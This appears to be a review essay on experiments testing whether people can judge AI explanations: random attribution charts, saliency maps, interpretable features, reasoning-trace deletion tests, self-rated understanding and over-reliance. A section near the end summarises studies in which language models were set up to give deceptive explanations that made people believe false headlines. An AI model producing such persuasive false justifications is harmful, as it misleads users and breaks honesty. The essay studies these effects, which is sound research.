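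*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found no such effect on satisfaction. Online workers solved chess puzzles with the help of recommended moves. A placebic explanation stated that the move was the most advantageous, while a useful one named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once. Among the 96 people who answered the final survey, satisfaction did not differ significantly between those who had seen placebic, useful or no explanations. The researchers claim in the abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality, but these data do not support that.

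Shymanski and colleagues suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Satisfaction also differs from trust, so the chess results do not directly contradict those from the nutrition app. But they do not support the claim that empty explanations raise trust, which still depends largely on an experiment with 30 people.

The chess experiment also suggests that people may not notice when an explanation is good. When workers later did puzzles without help, those who had received useful explanations scored higher than those who had received placebic ones (0.129 against 0.102, on a measure that rewards few moves and little time). Yet they did not rate their explanations as significantly more powerful, and their average rating was actually lower.

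### Random numbers as an explanation

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used random charts to test whether the content of an explanation helps people choose the better of two models. In the experiment, 796 online workers each compared ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, the worker saw both predictions for one listing, the error in each, and a bar chart of the facts that supposedly influenced each model most. The worker then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

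The bars came from one of four sources: ridge, lasso, SHAP or random numbers. Ridge and lasso are simple statistical models whose own weights can serve as an explanation. SHAP is a widely used method for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction. All the charts had the same style, so workers could not tell the sources apart.

| Correct choices | Random numbers | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
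|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 facts per listing | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| With 27 facts per listing | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

Overall, workers who saw random bars did about as well as those who saw lasso's real weights and somewhat better than those who saw ridge's. With the larger set of facts, the workers with random bars were right 60.2% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Random bars contain no information, so why did these workers do better than guessing?

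Dinu and colleagues suspect that the workers picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, even though the instructions had warned that this model would not always be better. It was better in six of the ten comparisons with 27 facts and five of the ten with 19, which closely matches the workers' results. The researchers did not test this directly, but if they are right, the workers relied on the errors shown on the screen and ignored the explanation.

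The likelihood ratio for that sign can be calculated from the experiment. With 27 facts, the better model had the smaller error 60% of the time and the worse model 40%, so the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With 19 facts, each model had the smaller error half the time, so the ratio is 1. These ratios apply to judging which model is more accurate, not whether the bars are faithful.

SHAP did best with 27 facts, but the comparison may also have been easier there because the two models differed more in accuracy. The models behind the SHAP charts had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the scores behind the ridge and lasso charts were about 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 facts, the ridge and lasso pairs were almost equally accurate, so even an excellent explanation would have had little difference to show.

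The mere presence of an explanation should have little effect on people's beliefs when explanations are easy to produce, whatever effect it has in practice. A developer can attach random bars or an empty "because" to any result, so an explanation is about as likely to accompany a false result as a true one (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The explanation's content can be more informative if it includes details that someone could check.

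### Elaborate charts

A hard-to-read chart may make a biased model look more trustworthy, because readers miss the bias that would have put them off. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a paper on charts that explain biased models, offers some support for this, reporting that better understanding went with less trust.

This is different from readers being impressed by complexity. The same paper summarises earlier research as finding that familiar, simple or attractive charts raise trust the most. Nourani and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which people lost trust when an explanation gave too little or too much detail. These findings do not show that elaborate charts are generally more persuasive.

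More detail does not necessarily help people judge a model either. Dinu and colleagues varied the number of bars in their charts from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that it affected how often workers chose the better model. The random charts had as many bars as the real ones and looked as polished, so a chart's appearance was no evidence of whether it was real (a likelihood ratio of 1). Outside the laboratory, a polished chart may indicate that someone had time and money, but it doesn't show that the numbers are correct, because plotting software draws wrong numbers just as neatly.

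### Features that seem to mean something

Features range from those with an obvious pattern to those that look like a jumble. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate how interpretable features in the small language model Pythia-70M were, from 0 to 100. Raters saw the tokens on which each feature was most active, sample texts with the active tokens highlighted, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed the feature. The raters then described and rated the feature, and did the same for neurons, the individual units of the network.

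| What people rated | Mean rating for neurons | Mean rating for features |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 most important for matching a verb to its subject | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 most important for identifying a profession from a biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The paper calls the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine learning researchers from an online group interested in AI safety. It acknowledges that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how features look to the general public.

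These ratings also measure whether a rater could find a pattern, not whether the pattern was correct. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. If the sample texts for a plural-noun feature happened to come from political news, a rater could confidently call it a politics feature and give it a high score.

A clear pattern can be very weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues found that random networks have many features that respond to one particular word, and such a feature would probably look clear to a human rater.

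A clear pattern may be more useful as a sign that a feature matters to the output, since important features received higher average ratings than random ones in both tasks in the table. But the averages alone aren't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

There is also evidence that people can read some features well enough to act on them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. A person then picked features that seemed irrelevant to the task, and the researchers removed them. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, which would be unlikely if the person had mostly misread the features. This is much better evidence than a rating, but obtaining it required someone who could change the model and measure the result.

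### A printed score for faithfulness

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) reports that laypeople put more trust in explanations that were more faithful, while domain experts put more trust in explanations that agreed with what they already knew. If laypeople could really perceive faithfulness, they would be better judges than the other experiments suggest.

But the researchers printed each explanation's faithfulness next to the picture, so participants did not have to detect it themselves. Each explanation consisted of a highlighted region and an "F-score" between 0 and 1. The score stands for how often a simple approximation of the model gives the same or a similar output on slightly altered versions of the input. The researchers taught participants how to interpret the score and used extreme values, such as 0.05 or 0.95. They also invented the models and drew the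 highlighted regions themselves.

The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. The doctors were the laypeople for telling male from female monarch butterflies, which only the students learned to do. The students were the laypeople for chest x-rays. In a third task, both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. None of these laypeople were typical members of the public, and computer science students are probably more comfortable than most people with a numerical score.

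After each explanation, participants chose whether to recommend or reject the model, on a scale from −2 to 2. Among those who knew the subject, highlighting the right part of the image raised the average by 0.95 to 1.81 points in every comparison. Among laypeople, a high F-score had less effect:

| Laypeople | Effect of a high F-score when the right region was highlighted | Effect when the wrong region was highlighted |
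|---|---|---|
| Doctors judging butterflies | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| Students judging x-rays | +0.32 | +0.09 |

Only the 0.80 (p = 0.0008) was statistically significant after correction for the study's 36 tests. The paper mistakenly gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, which this result would not pass, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014. For the x-rays, the claim about laypeople is based mostly on students' written comments. One student wrote that they used the F-score because they did not know whether the highlighted area was correct.

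The findings are much firmer for people who knew the subject. One doctor wrote that the highlighted area mattered more to them than any F-score. Checking that area is a reasonable way to see whether the model relied on the right part of the image, but only if the highlighting accurately reflects what the model computed, which medical knowledge cannot establish. So a doctor who is an expert on x-rays can still be misled by an explanation that highlights the correct part of a lung.

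A printed score could help non-experts, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate. The F-score measures agreement between the explanation's outputs and the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani used a similar measure, and the two explanations that concealed race scored 97.3% and 98.2%, almost the same as the 98.9% for the explanation that mentioned it. The students could not have used these scores to decide which explanation to believe. A very low score is more informative, because an explanation that often disagrees with the model's outputs cannot accurately describe how the model produces them.

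## Can people tell when they have misread a model?

To test whether people notice when they misread a model, researchers must know the right answer about the model and ask people how sure they are. Few experiments do both. The most direct test found that people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People's ratings of how well they understand an AI overall are somewhat related to what they know, but in one study these ratings stayed high until people saw their test results.

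### Saliency maps with a known answer

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this directly, using image classifiers whose behaviour they could check. They added written captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the photograph, the word "cab", or both. To see which it had learned, the researchers removed the captions and measured whether it still gave the right label.

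Fifty online workers then studied saliency maps for two of these networks, one trained with correct captions and the other with random ones. In each of six tasks, a worker looked at four pictures with their maps, rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

The workers identified the more important part only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They rated themselves "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so high confidence was almost useless as a sign that a worker had read a map correctly (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

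The network trained with random captions could not learn anything useful from them, and it recognised cabs from the photograph. Workers who saw its maps still rated the caption about as important as the photograph. The other network also relied more on the photograph for cabs, but workers thought the caption mattered more.

The maps may have caused the errors as much as the workers did. The researchers made the maps with two methods, and whenever one method led workers to the right answer, the other did not. The workers may have read the maps consistently while the maps pointed to the wrong part about half the time. Either way, the workers formed false beliefs about the network and could not tell from their own confidence that they were wrong.

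Kim and colleagues used the experiment to argue for their own method, TCAV, which estimates how much a concept such as "striped" affects a network's output. TCAV's scores closely matched the known answers, but the researchers did not show them to the workers, so the experiment does not establish that people would read them any better.

### Guessing a classifier's mistakes

Researchers also know which label a classifier gave, even when that label is wrong, so they can test whether people can guess it. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of each photograph. If the maps explained how the classifier processed the photograph,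 these workers should have guessed more accurately than the others.

They guessed worse. In a first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. The second experiment was stricter, because both groups saw the same 200 photographs and no worker took part in both groups. Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the error:

| Probable cause of the classifier's error | Photographs | Right without maps | Right with maps |
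|---|---|---|---|
| It went by one part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It confused two things that look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It went by the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
| All photographs | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The differences for look-alikes, for backgrounds and for all photographs together were statistically significant, but the small gains in the top two rows were not.

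Workers with saliency maps did much worse on background errors, although 18 photographs are too few to say by how much. This is surprising because maps can show that a classifier used the surroundings instead of the object, so they should be especially useful for these errors. In one of them, the classifier gave the label "shower curtain" to a bathroom with no curtain in it.

The task may have made the maps look worse than they are. Four of the five options came at random from the classifier's 1,000 labels, so the label it had given often stood out because it resembled the object. Workers could find that label from the photograph without considering how the classifier worked, and the five maps may have distracted them. Shen and Huang suggest other reasons, for instance that the maps may be poor when the classifier fails. They did not ask workers how confident they were, so we don't know whether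 those with maps realised that the maps weren't helping.

### Which sentences in a reasoning trace matter

A reasoning trace seems much easier to read than a saliency map. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a trace influence a later one. They used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 15 simple maths problems that both models solved. To find out which sentences had an influence, they used a removal test:

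1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers split its trace into sentences.
2. They choose a target sentence and delete one earlier sentence, keeping all the others.
3. The model writes the target sentence again from the shortened trace.
4. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence influenced the target.

In symbols, let q be the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on the sentences, and M the next sentence the model writes. Sentence c influences target sentence t if

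M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c),

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its most probable token, so without a deletion it would have written the same target again. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written that sentence again. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, out of 10. A score of 2 or less counted as a change and a score of 8 or more as no change, and the researchers left out the cases in between.

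One of their examples is a problem about James, who runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The target sentence in the trace states that each sprint is 60 metres. The candidates are four earlier sentences:

- A: James is doing sprints.
- B: The problem gives three sprints, three times a week, at 60 metres each.
- C: The model will break the problem down step by step.
- D: It will start by understanding the components.

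The correct answer is C, though most readers would probably choose B because it contains the 60 metres. Without sentence C, the model starts to write about what it should find first.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions like this one. Each question had one correct answer and included, as a hint, the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. The researchers paid bonuses for high scores. On average, people got 29% right, about two more questions out of 50 than the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

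Accuracy differed widely between the models, which the average doesn't show. People were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces, clearly better than guessing. On Qwen3-32B's traces they were right 20.9% of the time, worse than guessing, which suggests that the sentences that looked important were often the wrong ones. Levy and colleagues' description of the failure as universal fits the results for Qwen3-32B better than those for DeepSeek-R1.

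People often agreed even when they were wrong. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but the introduction and results section give 40%, and 42% of 25 questions would be 10.5.) The most popular answer was also right on 40% of all 50 questions, so choosing it was better than relying on one person.

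However, strong agreement did not help identify the questions the crowd got right. At least half of the participants gave the same answer on 10 of the 20 questions where the popular answer was right, and on 15 of the 30 where it was wrong. The rate was half in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so someone who asked several friends to read a trace could not have used how strongly they agreed to judge whether their answer was right.

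Participants also rated how well they expected to do, and these ratings did not track their scores (a rank correlation of −0.09). This is weak evidence about overconfidence because Levy and colleagues did not ask how sure people were of each answer, and because the scores were so close to chance that luck explains much of the variation between people. Guessing on 50 such questions would produce a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Even people with a good sense of their own ability could not have predicted much of this variation.

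### Is deleting a sentence a fair test?

A sentence can matter to a model's reasoning even if deleting it changes nothing. One question was about a problem in which Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. In the target sentence, the model works out that Charleston has 4 times 20. Most participants chose an earlier sentence that gave the ratio between the two cities, and the model does need that ratio to multiply by 4. But the trace repeats the ratio just before the target, so the model didn't need the earlier copy, and the test counted the answer as wrong.

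The tiny model with two interchangeable units has the same problem, because switching off either one changes nothing. Repetition doesn't explain everything in the sheep problem, because the correct answer, the sentence that gives Seattle's 20 sheep, also repeated a number the trace had already mentioned.

Deletion can also change the order of the text without changing the reasoning. In the sprint example, the 60 metres might have appeared a sentence or two later, but the test covers only the next sentence, not the final answer. Because the model always picks the most probable token, a slight shift in the probabilities can also switch it to another opening that was almost as likely.

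However, the participants knew the standard, because they were asked to pick the sentence whose removal would make the model write a significantly different target, and the hint showed how the text would change. Some of their mistakes also had nothing to do with repeated facts. In a problem about discounted glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." When that sentence was removed, the model went straight to its conclusion. Most participants thought the question depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price.

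A reader who took the question as a reaction to the arithmetic would have been wrong about what triggered it, at least by this test. This matters because expressions of doubt help make a trace look like human thought. If a stock phrase 17 sentences earlier can determine whether the model expresses doubt, the doubt is poor evidence that the model detected a possible error in its calculation.

The experiment is good evidence that people cannot predict how a deletion will affect a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand which facts the model used. To test whether they misunderstand this, researchers could change a fact, such as the number of sheep in Seattle, everywhere it appears and ask people which later sentences would change. Harder problems might also give different results, since both models solved every problem in this experiment.

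### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their experiments, laypeople rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain how something worked. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

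One likely reason people overestimate their understanding of a system is that they can name its parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that they do not know what a complete explanation would contain. Someone asked for a country's capital can tell whether they know it, but an explanation of a machine has no such obvious end point.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who use explanations of an AI. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. A coloured table showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also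 view more loans, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction.

Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did the study online on their own. At several points during the study, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of each fact, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood how the facts interact.

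| When they rated their understanding | With a researcher (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants had to predict the model's estimates for new loans or pick the riskiest or safest of three. Guessing would get 1.86 of the eight questions right. The online group got 2.66 right and the supervised group 2.85, so they had learned a little.

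The online participants did not notice this themselves. Their ratings of their own understanding hardly changed when they wrote down how the model works or took the test. The ratings fell sharply when they saw the results, to below where they had been before participants saw any explanations. In the supervised group, almost half of the participants had already lowered their rating after writing down how the model works. The supervised group spent an average of 11 minutes on this and the online group 7, so writing an explanation may reveal gaps only to people who make an effort.

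The study cannot show exactly how overconfident people were, because a rating of 4.75 out of 7 does not correspond to a particular number of right answers. The drop at the end may also be partly disappointment, since even online participants with five right answers, far more than average, tended to lower their rating. The study also had no group that spent the same time with the loans without seeing explanations, so the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 could come from seeing more examples.

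Comments from the six participants who thought aloud suggest how the misunderstandings arose. These participants looked for rules in a few loans and did not always know when a rule would hold for other loans. One could not make sense of self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and overlooked the effect of other facts, such as gender. In this kind of model, the effect of one fact can depend on the others, so a reader can misunderstand the model as a whole even if every number in the table is accurate.

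### Findings about a language model's internals

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on a Llama model. To find out whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers, one student gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result looks striking, but the student was not sure how to draw general conclusions from it.

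When the researchers asked students for their opinions on interpretability techniques, several declined to give one or said they trusted the logit lens because of their contact with the people running the workshop. Trusting someone who knows the subject can be reasonable, but a student whose trust comes entirely from the instructor will trust a misleading readout as much as an accurate one.

The workshop made some students more confident that they could explain how language models produce text and others less confident. Those who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations. That may be right, but people who start near the top of a scale can also drop the furthest, and the workshop did not test whose confidence was justified.

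Non-experts can also have trouble telling a finding from a fault. In a pilot of PatchLens with ten philosophy students, a stray space at the end of a prompt caused misleading output, and two students lost confidence in the tool. Their doubt was justified because this was a bug, but a correct result can look just as suspicious. For example, a researcher learns something when activation patching leaves the answer unchanged, but a beginner may think the prompt was badly written or the tool is broken.

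The later trial had 61 participants without a background in AI. About half used PatchLens, and the others used Transformer Explainer, which teaches how a language model is built. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text, then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could explain nine topics the questions had covered.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
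|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 57% | 67% |
| Average self-rating, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Topics where the self-rating exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

These results are weak evidence that PatchLens made people overconfident. The differences between the groups in knowledge and in self-ratings could both be due to chance. The last row also depends on converting a five-point rating into a percentage, and the researchers point out that a 3 does not mean someone expects to be right half the time. Still, one of the largest gaps among PatchLens users concerned the difference between a confident model and a correct one.

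In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to answer more questions correctly, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. It is less clear whether people knew which topics they had understood, partly because 15 of them gave themselves the same rating on all nine. The trial suggests that non-experts have a rough sense of their general knowledge, but someone with good general knowledge could still misread a particular readout.

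### Do data scientists do better?

In the study of reasoning traces, participants with more technical knowledge scored no higher than the others. The 68 who were familiar with such traces scored 29%, and the 12 who were not scored 30%. A background in science or engineering made no significant difference either.

A stronger test comes from Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), who observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a set of census records from 1994, a model that predicted from them whether a person had a high income, and a tool that drew charts of how the model used each fact. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find:

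| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| For some high earners, the average age of 38 replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| The same kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns contained the same information on education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

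Participants noticed only 2.5 problems each on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more testing, counted as noticing one. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 raised the predicted income more than any other age and did not know why, but concluded that it "makes sense". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

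Their confidence depended partly on the task. It averaged below 5 only on the question about the twenty errors, which most of them saw they could not answer well. They seem to have noticed when a task was obviously too hard, but not when they had missed something in a chart that looked clear.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who worked with machine learning. Half of them used charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each fact, so its charts show the model itself. The others used SHAP charts of a more complicated model. People with the simpler charts answered more questions about their charts correctly and were more confident that they understood them, so confidence went along with accuracy between the two tools.

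The researchers rearranged the names of the facts in the charts for about half of the participants in each group, so that the least important facts appeared most important. This did not significantly change how reasonable participants found the explanations or how well they thought they understood them. Most participants thought the model was ready for use, although the more experienced ones were less easily misled by the false charts.

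The false charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, even though the researchers had changed only the explanation. The participants sensed that something was wrong but blamed the model, and their confidence in the explanation stayed about the same.

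## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Explanations sometimes lead people to accept more wrong answers. This seems to depend largely on whether an explanation helps people find the AI's mistakes or only gives them more reasons to agree.

### How to separate persuasion from information

Suppose people accept more of an AI's answers after reading its explanations. The explanations may have helped them recognise right answers, or may have talked them into accepting whatever the AI produced. Researchers can tell the difference if some of the answers are wrong. They show one group the answers alone and another group the answers with explanations, then compare two rates:

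- R, the share of right answers that people accept
- W, the share of wrong answers that people accept, which measures over-reliance

An explanation that only persuades people raises the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers by about the same amount, while one that informs them widens the gap between the two rates. An explanation can also do both. If acceptance of right answers rises from 60% to 80% and acceptance of wrong answers rises from 50% to 55%, people over-rely more often but are also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

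### Exam problems that people could not check

An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used eight problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics of each subject but could rarely solve the problems. They earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether the AI's answer was right.

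The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers, half of them wrong. Each of five groups had 25 people and saw something different:

- only the answer
- the answer and DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace by another model
- the answer and a one-sided explanation by another model, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong
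- the answer and arguments for and against it

The study reports R and accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct. W follows from these. Because half of the answers were right,

accuracy = ½ × R + ½ × (1 − W), so W = 1 − (2 × accuracy − R).

For reasoning traces, accuracy was 60.4% and R was 76.0%, so W = 1 − (1.208 − 0.760) = 0.552, or about 55%. Another table in the study reports W directly, but the value differs slightly because the study's tables are not fully consistent.

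| What people saw | Right answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (W), calculated | W, as printed | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 47% | 41% |

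People who saw reasoning traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but at most two points more of the wrong ones, and they were as accurate as people who saw arguments for and against. These results don't fit the abstract's description of traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". The description fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since people who saw them accepted the largest share of wrong answers, but even these explanations increased acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

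The last column of the table shows what the study calls false trust. It was highest among people who saw only the answer, although the researchers claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. They suggest in a footnote that people without explanations knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, the explanations must have given the other groups some useful information.

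According to the study's printed figures, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw either a summary or arguments for and against than when they saw the answer alone. The study claims that only the arguments had both effects.

All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The 4-point rise with one-sided explanations and the 7-point drop with arguments for and against are both well within that margin. Reliably detecting a 7-point drop would take about 730 judgements of wrong answers, or more than 180 people, per group.

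The rise in R with traces is just large enough to be distinguishable from chance. But the true margin of error is wider because each person made several judgements, and with five groups, some differences will look large by chance. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether traces inform people.

Other research suggests more clearly that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong answers. The same paper cites a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. It also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was correct.

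### Longer explanations and higher confidence

There is also good evidence that adding text can raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the probability the model assigned to those answers being right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw questions with a model's answer and its normal explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

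The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

| Model | Using the model's own confidence | Using people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
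| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People also tended to overestimate the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. Some gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The others added reasons, and their median length was 24 to 34 words for the short versions and 64 to 115 for the long ones. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and most confident in answers with long explanations.

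Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference. The explanations were persuasive without being informative. Placebic explanations raise the same concern, but the explanations here contained actual reasons.

The experiment measured confidence rather than acceptance, and the models are now old. In the multiple-choice tasks, however, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model was on the same questions (33% versus 39%).

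### Explanations for false claims

An explanation can also be designed to mislead. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this on news headlines with 589 people. Some saw an AI give headlines the wrong label, such as "true" for a false story, while others also saw it justify the label. The justification made people believe false headlines more, and true headlines less, than the wrong label did alone.

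Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. The team's earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports both findings with 1,192 participants. But people may already lean towards the truth about a headline, which would leave an honest explanation less room than a deceptive one to change their minds, so falsehoods may not be inherently more convincing.

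Logically invalid explanations seemed less credible to people and misled them less. Readers can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow even if they know nothing about the news story or the model. But if a valid argument starts from a false premise, checking its logic won't reveal the mistake.

This experiment is strong evidence that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. It does not show how often this happens when a model is simply mistaken, because explanations written to justify a falsehood may be more persuasive than those an ordinary model gives for its errors.

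### Saliency maps

Researchers have tested saliency maps on people more often than most other kinds of explanation. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how the maps affect people's performance, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. In at least one condition or measure, 26 of these 47 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. These counts overlap because many studies had mixed results. They don't measure the size of the effects, and barely half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

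Several studies found that maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. People tend to infer that the AI is right when a map highlights an informative part of the image. In one medical study, maps led even experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

The benefits of the maps depended on the task. They helped most consistently with detecting that a model relied on something it shouldn't. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, they tended to help more when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as identifying a bird or reading a scan, they helped only when the AI was right.

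Most users of an image classifier want to know about the image, so a map tends to help them when the classifier is right and they could have safely accepted its answer without the map. Müller suggests that this differs from tasks about the AI because, in those tasks, a map can reveal that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. In tasks about the image, on this account, the map has to direct people to the right information, which it can do only if the model used that information.

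### When an explanation makes checking easy

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed people mazes with four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong 20% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

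The researchers varied how hard it was to solve the maze and to check the route:

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50), but not noticeably in small or medium ones |
| Written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted route | Over-reliance was about the same as with no explanation |
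| Route turns blue after it crosses a wall | None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Over-reliance fell |

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × B > c,

where p is the probability that the AI is right, B is the reward for a correct answer and c is the cost of checking. With p at 80%, a check that always led to the correct exit would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents with the large bonus, but only 0.2 cents with the small one. A highlighted route lowers c. In a small maze, people can find the exit themselves almost as easily, so the route saves them little.

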